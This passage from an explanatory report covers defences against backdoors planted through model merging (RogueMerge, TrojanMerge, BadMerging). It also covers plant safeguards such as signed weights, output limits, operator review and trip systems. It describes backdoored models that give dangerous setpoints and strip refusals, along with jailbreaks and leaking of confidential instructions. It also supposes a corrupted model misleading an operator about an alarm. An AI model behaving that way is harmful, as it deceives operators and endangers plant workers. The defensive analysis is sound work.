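Average accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points in the BadMerging test and 4 in the LoBAM test. Almost nine-tenths of the BadMerging loss came from two of the six tasks. Accuracy dropped from 62% to 46% on satellite images and from 43% to 33% on traffic signs, but hardly changed on pet breeds and small everyday photographs. This may be because the ImageNet pictures used for the repair are mostly of everyday subjects. If so, a plant that tried a similar repair would need data covering its unusual operating conditions.

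The method would need redesigning for text, because it relies on a visual pattern and a fixed set of labels.

### Clipping, fine-tuning, distillation and pruning

Zhang and colleagues tested several repairs on language models against RogueMerge. They measured the cost with a utility ratio, which compares the merged model with the base model on each of N tasks and averages the results:

utility = (1/N) × the sum over all tasks of (merged model's score ÷ base model's score)

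A ratio of 100% means that the merged model does as well as the base model on average, not that it answers every question correctly. Clean merges scored 123% because fine-tuning had improved the models at their tasks. Because the ratio is an average, a large gain on one task can hide a loss on another. For example, a merged model that scored 220%, 100%, 100% and 72% of the base model's level on four tasks would have a utility of 123% despite losing more than a quarter of the base model's ability on the last one. A gain that large is possible, since a clean model fine-tuned to follow instructions reached 226% on that task before merging.

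**Norm clipping** limits the size of each task vector. If the size ‖τ‖ exceeds a threshold c, the defender multiplies the vector by c/‖τ‖. With a threshold of 1, the vector (3, 4), whose size is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Clipping needs no data, but a defender who doesn't know which vector is malicious has to apply the same limit to the benign ones.

Zhang and colleagues tried three thresholds. The loosest reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99.3% to 80% and utility from 132% to 130%. The middle one reduced them to 40.5% and 123%, and the strictest to 0 and 112%. They call this trade-off prohibitive, which seems too strong for the backdoor, because the 132% included a boost from how the attacker prepared the malicious model. A clean merge scored 123%, only 11 points more than the merge with the strictest threshold, which was still better than its base model on average. Some plants might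 accept that loss to remove a hidden command.

Clipping was less successful against the other attacks. At the strictest threshold, the merged model revealed its confidential instructions 66% of the time, down from 78%, and jailbreaks succeeded 29.5% of the time, down from 69.8%. Injected instructions succeeded 36.7% of the time, close to the 33% to 34% rate for a clean merge, so clipping removed most of the increase that attack caused.

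Clipping a vector shrinks it without changing its direction, which has the same effect as lowering its merging coefficient. The result therefore suggests that the RogueMerge backdoor might not survive very small coefficients, which the coefficient test did not include.

Fine-tuning the malicious model on clean instruction data before merging left the backdoor's success at 98.3%, and more rounds of training didn't help. The clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them provides little signal to change the weights behind the backdoor. Jailbreaking fell more, from 69.8% to 58.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the weights for following instructions overlap with those for harmful answers, so retraining the first also alters the second.

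**Distillation** trains one model to imitate another. With a smaller trusted model as the teacher, it reduced one attack's backdoor success to 59.8%, while utility fell only from 132% to 130%. Backdoor success for the other attacks fell by at most 4.3 percentage points.

**Pruning** removes the weights that contribute most to an unwanted behaviour. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the three attacks other than the backdoor. It reduced prompt injection from 49% to 45%, jailbreaking from 69.8% to 63% and the leaking of confidential instructions from 78% to 37.3%, with almost no loss of utility. They describe these reductions as slight, although leaking fell by more than half. They selected the weights using samples of the attack itself, which a defender would not have for a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

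The attacker had not adapted the malicious models to any of these repairs, so the results may flatter them.

### Safety-aware merging

A team can also repair a merge while choosing the merging coefficients. The method from Hammoud and colleagues does this by including safety examples in the search for coefficients. Li and colleagues applied it to the two models prepared for TrojanMerge, an attack that removes refusals when the models are merged. The search gave nearly all the weight to one model.

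Li and colleagues count this as a success for the attack because the defence did not produce a balanced and safe merge. The merge did fail, since the team wanted two sets of skills and got roughly one. But TrojanMerge only works when both models are merged in similar proportions, so a share close to zero for one of them should also stop the attack, much as not merging them would.

The merged model's safety depends on which model received the weight. Li and colleagues do not report a harmful response rate for the merged model. If it behaved like the more heavily weighted model alone, it might still answer about a quarter of harmful requests, as five of the six modified models did before merging. The split must also be extremely lopsided, since shares of 0.9 and 0.1 did not fully stop the attack on Mistral.

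A plant could use this outcome as a warning if somebody checks the coefficients. Otherwise, an automated process might save the file as a successful merge, and the engineers would discover only later that one contributor's knowledge was missing. They also could not tell from the warning which model to blame, because the two models are harmful only together. Safety examples cannot steer the search away from a backdoor if they do not contain its trigger.

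### Comparing the defences

The results column shows the attack success rate before and after the repair, separated by an arrow. The percentages for image classifiers are not comparable with those for language models, because attack success and ordinary performance mean different things for each.

| Defence | Data needed | Attacks tested | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image classifiers** | | | | |
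| Dilution by nine clean models | None | BadNets, BadMerging | Below 0.3% for BadNets; 27% and 84% for BadMerging | No loss of accuracy |
| Subtraction, ten models for one task | Any dataset | BadMerging | 27% → 17–21%; 84% → 65–67% | Under 0.5 points |
| Subtraction, six tasks | Any dataset | BadMerging, LoBAM | 98% → 64%; 86% → 9% | About 20 points |
| Resetting suspicious weights | Unlabelled examples of each task | Several backdoors | 2–10 points lower | About 1% |
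| Training a counteracting model | 10,000 general images | BadMerging, LoBAM | 98% → 0.5%; 86% → 4% | 4–5 points on average |
| **Language models** | | | | |
| Strict norm clipping | None | RogueMerge backdoor | 99.3% → 0% | Utility 132% → 112% |
| Fine-tuning | Clean instruction data | RogueMerge backdoor | 99.3% → 98.3% | None |
| Distillation | A trusted teacher model | RogueMerge backdoor | 99.3% → 59.8% | Utility 132% → 130% |
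| Pruning | Attack samples and clean instruction data | Other RogueMerge attacks | 49% → 45%; 70% → 63%; 78% → 37% | Almost none |
| Safety-aware merging | Safety examples | TrojanMerge | Nearly all weight on one model; harmful rate not reported | Most of the other model's skills |

### Damage that an average can hide

An average benchmark score would probably not reveal that a repair had damaged a plant model's response to rare emergencies. This is an inference, because the published tests contain no plant emergencies. Suppose a plant tests its advisory model with 2,000 questions, of which 10 concern emergencies. If the model answered all ten correctly before a repair and none after it, the overall score falls by only half a percentage point. A team willing to give up 1% of accuracy for security would accept the repaired model.

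An emergency response resembles a backdoor, because an unusual input, such as a rare combination of alarms, produces a specific output that is very different from the normal one. A repair that resets weights that react strongly to small changes in the input might therefore remove the emergency response along with the backdoor. Clipping weakens everything a contributor's model learned, and a response learned from only a few examples may become too weak to survive.

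The plant would therefore need to score the model on emergencies separately, before and after the repair. If the repaired model handled 200 representative emergency scenarios without a failure, its failure rate in similar situations would probably be below 1.5%. If the emergency score drops, the plant should reject the repair even if the average score improves.

### Alternatives to merging

A plant can also avoid the problem by not merging. What follows is reasoned from how merging works, and is not a measured comparison.

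A plant could keep the contributed models separate instead of merging them, and route each request to one model. A question about alarm logs would go to the alarm model, and a question about setpoints to the setpoint model. Because no contributor's weights would alter another's model, a backdoor in the alarm model could not directly corrupt the setpoint advice, and models from two colluding contributors would never be combined. The plant would also run exactly the weights it had tested.

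With routing, however, a crude backdoor that a merge might have removed by accidentally diluting it would keep its full strength. The router is also another part that can fail, especially if it is itself a model, although letting the operator choose the task from a menu would avoid that. Bad advice can still spread as text if one model's answer becomes part of another's input.

Separate models also need more memory. Four language models with 8 billion weights each, stored at two bytes per weight, take 64 GB, compared with 16 GB for a single merged model. One base model with four LoRA adapters would need little more than 16 GB, but the software must load only one adapter at a time, because two loaded together add their changes just as a merge does.

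The other alternative is joint retraining, in which the company fine-tunes a trusted base model on data from all its sites. Nobody else's fine-tuned weights enter the model, so a merge attack can't work. The company can also decide how many emergency examples to include and investigate a bad answer by checking the training data. But an attacker could still poison that data, and retraining takes far more computing than merging. It also requires the sites to pool their process data, which firms may have chosen merging to avoid. Joint retraining is therefore more realistic for one company with several plants than for a group of competitors.

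## What in the plant can stop a bad recommendation?

If a backdoor survives the merge, the scans and any repair, an advisory model may recommend a dangerous setpoint, but the recommendation must still pass several barriers before it can cause an accident. The table shows how these barriers would affect two recommendations for the vessel described earlier, which normally runs at 80 °C and has an alarm at 90 °C and a trip at 95 °C. Nobody seems to have tested the barriers against a corrupted merged model, so the outcomes are inferences from how each barrier works.

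| Barrier | 93 °C recommended | 88 °C recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the model | Catches the backdoor only if a test contains the trigger | The same |
| Automatic output limit | Stops it if the limit is no higher than the alarm | Stops it only if the limit is tighter |
| Operator review | An alert operator may refuse a setpoint above the alarm | Looks reasonable |
| Ordinary control and alarms | Alarm after about 29 minutes | No alarm until something else fails |
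| Interlocks | Act only if a condition they watch for arises | The same |
| Safety instrumented system | Acts only if a disturbance adds another 2 °C | Acts 8.6 minutes after the cooling fault |

### Approving the exact model

A plant should approve one particular file of weights, not a model's name or supplier, and enforce that approval with a digital signature. The engineer who approves the merged model computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key that nobody else holds. The computer that runs the model recalculates the hash, checks the signature with the matching public key, and refuses to load a file that fails. This check catches weights that an intruder swaps or alters after approval, but not a backdoor that was already there when the engineer signed.

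A supplier's signature on a contributed model does not cover the merged model, because merging changes the weights. The plant has to sign the merged file and keep a record of its origin. The record should list the exact base model, each contributed model with its supplier and hash, the merging method, every coefficient and, for DARE, the random seed that determined which entries to drop. A second engineer can then repeat the merge and compare the resulting weights with those in the file awaiting approval. Comparing weights is safer than comparing hashes, because rounding differences between computers may change the hash. If a supplier later turns out to be malicious, the plant can also use these records to find which of its models contain that supplier's work.

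The plant should also keep earlier approved versions of the model so that it can return to one quickly. This doesn't help if the earlier version contains the same backdoor. If a malicious adapter entered the merge in March and first caused trouble in September, going back to the August version would leave the backdoor in place. The plant would need the origin record to see that its last version without the adapter dates from February.

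Retesting after every merge is easier to enforce when software requires it. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies such a rule to PLC code written by language models. Its system, which the robot maker KUKA uses, discards all earlier test results whenever the code changes, because even a small edit can affect several checks. Before delivery, it also confirms that the file matches the last version that compiled successfully. A plant could treat merged models the same way, although tests of a language model are less conclusive than tests of a short program.

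### Testing control logic before it runs

If the model writes control logic, engineers can test that logic before it reaches a controller. In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, a refinery program had to use a setpoint of 500 when a flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed. An early version compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. The system found the error by running the program with a forced low flow, then corrected the code. With one language model, adding runtime tests like this to review and compilation raised the average score for matching a reference program's outputs from 43.7 to 54.1 out of 100, but many programs still behaved wrongly.

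A closed-loop simulation, as in the PLCWorld benchmark, includes the plant's response to each command. Recorded data cannot replace this, because a recorded temperature stays the same whatever the program does to the steam valve.

Whether a simulation catches a bad program depends on its plant model. Suppose a generated program sets the vessel to 88 °C. If the cooling then fails, the operator has 6.5 minutes between the alarm and the trip. A simulator in which the vessel warms half as fast as the real one would show 13 minutes, so the program would wrongly pass a ten-minute minimum. A simulation that doesn't include a cooling failure would show no problem. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked PLCWorld's simulated responses against measurements from physical equipment.

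Formal verification uses logic to prove or disprove that a program has a stated property. *SoK* (Sun, Mera and colleagues, 2020), a review of attacks on PLC programs and defences against them, describes two main types. Model checking searches the program's reachable states for one that breaks the property. Theorem proving derives the property from logical rules and usually takes considerable manual work.

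An engineer might use a model checker to prove that the steam valve never opens while the tank is nearly empty. The checker covers rare combinations of inputs as well as common ones, so nobody has to guess what activates a fault. It could find a fault like the one in the *RTL-Breaker* arbiter, which appeared for only one of 16 request patterns. However, the proof applies to the generated program and not to the language model that wrote it, so each new program needs its own proof.

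A proof also covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. Sun and colleagues found that many studies define properties by hand and try them on a few simple cases, and that attackers have exploited properties left unstated. If nobody states that a vessel must vent before it opens, a program that skips the venting can pass. Proving a property about the vessel's temperature also requires a model of how the vessel responds, and an error in that model can invalidate the proof.

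Specifications contain mistakes too. Tu and colleagues audited 117 published verification tasks for PLC code and revised 53 of them. The faults included wrong constants, contradictions and properties that hold for any program. Sabotaged logic would pass a check against a property of that last kind. In a separate check, their verification tools gave no definite answer for any of the 174 properties for programs with timers. Timers are common in industrial control, so a plant needs a rule that an inconclusive result does not count as a pass.

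### Automatic limits on the output

A small program between the model and the controller can reject any recommendation outside a fixed range. The model must not be able to change the range. The program should openly reject a bad value rather than trim it, because if it cut 93 °C to 85 °C, the operator would see a plausible number and no sign that anything had gone wrong.

The alarm limit of 90 °C is an obvious maximum, but it would let the 88 °C recommendation through. A better maximum comes from the time an operator needs to respond. With the same cooling fault as before, a vessel running at temperature S gives the operator this long between the alarm and the trip:

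time = 20 × ln((S − 70) / (S − 75)) minutes

If the plant requires at least ten minutes, S can be at most about 82.7 °C. A limit at that temperature would stop both bad recommendations, but it would also stop good ones. If the most efficient setpoint is sometimes 85 °C, the operators have to give up that saving or protect the plant another way.

Limiting the size of each change is useful but does not replace a fixed range. If the software allows increases of up to 2 °C, four recommendations in a row can raise the vessel from 80 °C to 88 °C. Checks on individual actions can also miss a harmful combination. In the Tennessee Eastman episode, every action passed and the simulated plant still tripped.

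### Operator review

Requiring an operator to approve every recommendation may not be enough to stop a bad one. Experiments suggest that people often accept wrong automated advice even when they have the information to reject it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) measured this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, with 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. After one training session, the students diagnosed faults such as blocked valves and defective sensors. Fourteen worked without help, and the other 42 had one of three versions of an automated aid. The first only named the fault, the second also recommended actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student agreed. The researchers warned these 42 students that the aid was not perfect and told them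 to check its diagnoses. The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and then wrong about one.

Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 who worked without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The three versions did not differ significantly, although with only 14 students per version the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Restricting a model to giving advice may therefore not make people much more critical of it.

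Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading needed to expose the error. Those who accepted it spent less time on each reading than those who did not. A log showing that an operator opened all the right screens would therefore be weak evidence of a careful check.

*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports a lower error rate in a similar experiment with 88 students. Of the students who had never seen the aid fail, 20.4% followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen it fail once before. This suggests that plants should include wrong recommendations in operator training. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference. That is some evidence against a long run of good advice making operators careless, but a two-hour laboratory experiment cannot show what happens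 over months of routine work.

An attacker may also get more than one attempt. If an operator accepts one wrong recommendation in five, and a backdoor activates on five independent occasions, the chance that the operator accepts at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In practice, an operator who catches the first one will probably be more careful afterwards, but the next shift benefits only if the operator reports it.

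These participants were students, not experienced operators, but in one respect their task was easier than a plant operator's, because the readings contradicted the wrong diagnosis. No reading contradicts a recommendation of 88 °C, since nothing has gone wrong yet. Advice given before a fault appears is often hard to check for this reason. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant in which an AI system names the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounds. The operator gains time but may have little evidence to check the prediction against.

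More explanation may not help people catch a bad recommendation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment outside industrial control, people received advice that was right 75% of the time. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, but about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Richer interfaces did not help them tell good advice from bad. In one of the two versions the paper compares, people followed correct advice more often than in the other (77.4% versus 67.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4% versus 43.8%).

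An operator who rejects bad advice must also find the right action. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two best answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they gave the correct answer only 28.9% of the time. The questions were hard for the model and probably for the participants too. An operator who distrusts a recommendation during an unfamiliar fault could have similar trouble finding the right action.

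Evidence on time pressure is mixed and comes mostly from quick visual tasks. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure, and it was slightly lower with an automated aid than without one. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that hurried people relied more on an automated system. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44.4% under high pressure and 31.1% under low pressure, but the difference between these drops was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each level of pressure, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

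An operator considering a setpoint of 88 °C is usually in no hurry. If the cooling later fails and the alarm sounds, the operator will be under time pressure and may turn to the same model for help.

Making a decision before seeing the advice reduces over-reliance, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For example, an engineer could enter 80 °C before the screen shows the model's 88 °C, and would then see the difference even if 88 °C looked plausible on its own. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, also favour tools that add deliberate friction so that operators keep questioning the advice. Friction takes time, so a plant would probably reserve it for large or unusual changes.

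### Ordinary control, alarms and interlocks

An ordinary controller does not check whether a setpoint is sensible, so it follows a bad recommendation as accurately as a good one. An alarm on the difference between the temperature and the setpoint does not go off while the vessel stays close to the wrong setpoint. The fixed alarm at 90 °C catches the 93 °C recommendation, but only once the vessel reaches 90 °C, and someone must then respond.

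An interlock can act without waiting for a person. For example, one that closes the steam valve when cooling water stops flowing would remove a source of heat before the vessel reached the alarm limit, even if the operator had accepted 88 °C. But if deposits inside the cooling coil blocked heat transfer while the water kept flowing, the same interlock would do nothing. Interlocks cover only the conditions their designers foresaw, and maintenance staff may bypass one and forget to restore it.

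### A trip that the model cannot change

The safety instrumented system measures the temperature with its own sensor and shuts the process down at 95 °C, no matter who chose the setpoint. It does not assess the recommendation, so it works even against a backdoor that nobody has detected, provided that neither the model nor the computers it runs on can change the trip limit.

The system does not prevent every kind of harm. It does nothing at 93 °C, because the vessel has not reached the limit. A trip may prevent a fire, but the plant could still lose days of production, which might be all an attacker wants. The system also responds only to the hazards it measures. A model that recommends the wrong proportion of two ingredients could ruin a batch without causing a dangerous rise in temperature.

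Separation matters because of how the chances of failure combine. Suppose the output limit misses one dangerous recommendation in 10, the operator accepts one in five, and the safety system fails once in every 100 times that the plant needs it. If these failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0002

That is one in 5,000. Suppose the output limit also came from the corrupted model, and the model's output always convinces the operator. The first two barriers then fail together whenever the backdoor activates, and the share rises to one in 100. If the model can also change the trip limit, all three can fail at once. These figures are invented, but they show why extra barriers add little protection if one fault can defeat them all.

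An attacker can also target the safety system directly. Triton, one of the attacks Sun and colleagues cite, was malware aimed at a safety instrumented system. Separate sensors and logic are not enough if an intruder can reprogram the logic over the network.

### Barriers that fail together

A plant can lose this independence without noticing by using the same model to recommend setpoints and explain alarms. Suppose the operator has accepted 88 °C, the cooling fails, and the alarm sounds two minutes later. A corrupted model might attribute the alarm to a faulty sensor, and the operator could spend the remaining 6.5 minutes checking the sensor. The alarm screen should therefore show the raw measurements and a fixed written response that does not come from the model.

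Checking a recommendation with a second model is better than not checking it, but two merged models may share a contributor or a base model. BadMerging partly exploits a weakness in the base model, so in principle one trigger could affect both models. A conventional calculation of the safe temperature range would be more independent than a second model and easier to test.

It is also a mistake to let a model write the logic that is meant to limit it. If an engineer asks a backdoored model for a program that includes the setpoint range, it might write a maximum of 95 °C instead of 82 °C. Tests from the same model could repeat the error, as in the PLCWorld handover example. Someone who has not relied on the model should write the limits, the interlocks and the properties to verify, based on the plant's own hazard study.

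### Official guidance and standards

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and equipment that monitor and control physical processes. Their partners were the US National Security Agency and FBI, and the cyber security authorities of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance has four principles:

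- understand the risks of AI and train staff to deal with them
- assess whether AI is the right tool for the particular job
- set up governance and testing
- build oversight and fail-safe measures into the system

The agencies warn that attackers can manipulate AI models to produce wrong results or bypass safety measures, but they do not mention model merging. Much of their advice on suppliers would still help against a merge attack. They tell plants to ask vendors how a product uses AI, where its models come from and where they run. They also say that vendors should disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and that plants should be able to switch AI features off.

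They also recommend a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. The minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software. A plant that wants to know which contributed models a vendor merged, and with what coefficients, should probably ask for those details explicitly.

The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They want people involved in critical actions and advise plants to pass AI recommendations through their existing procedures for approving changes. They expect human oversight to help catch errors, though the experiments only partly support this. They also warn that staff may rely too heavily on AI and lose manual skills, and they suggest training operators to check the AI's output against other sensors.

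The agencies' fail-safe advice is close to the independence argument. They say a plant should set thresholds at which it returns to conventional automation or manual control, know how to bypass or replace the AI system, and include AI failures in its emergency procedures. They also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access to it. Their advice to keep refining models with new data needs care with merged models, because each refinement creates a new set of weights to approve. The agencies do ask for validation in a simulated environment before deployment.

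The agencies state that all of this guidance is voluntary and overrides no existing law. They add that current AI standards mostly suit office and business computing, but they point to several from the European standards body ETSI, including one on securing the data supply chain.

Older industrial standards cover the engineered barriers. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, IEC 61511 applies it to safety instrumented systems in process plants, and IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. These standards are binding only where a regulator, statute or contract requires them. Some duties are already law. US process safety regulations, for instance, require plants that handle large quantities of hazardous chemicals to review changes in technology and procedures before making them. A plant covered by those rules would be wise to decide, before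 installing its first merged model, whether replacing that model would count as such a change.
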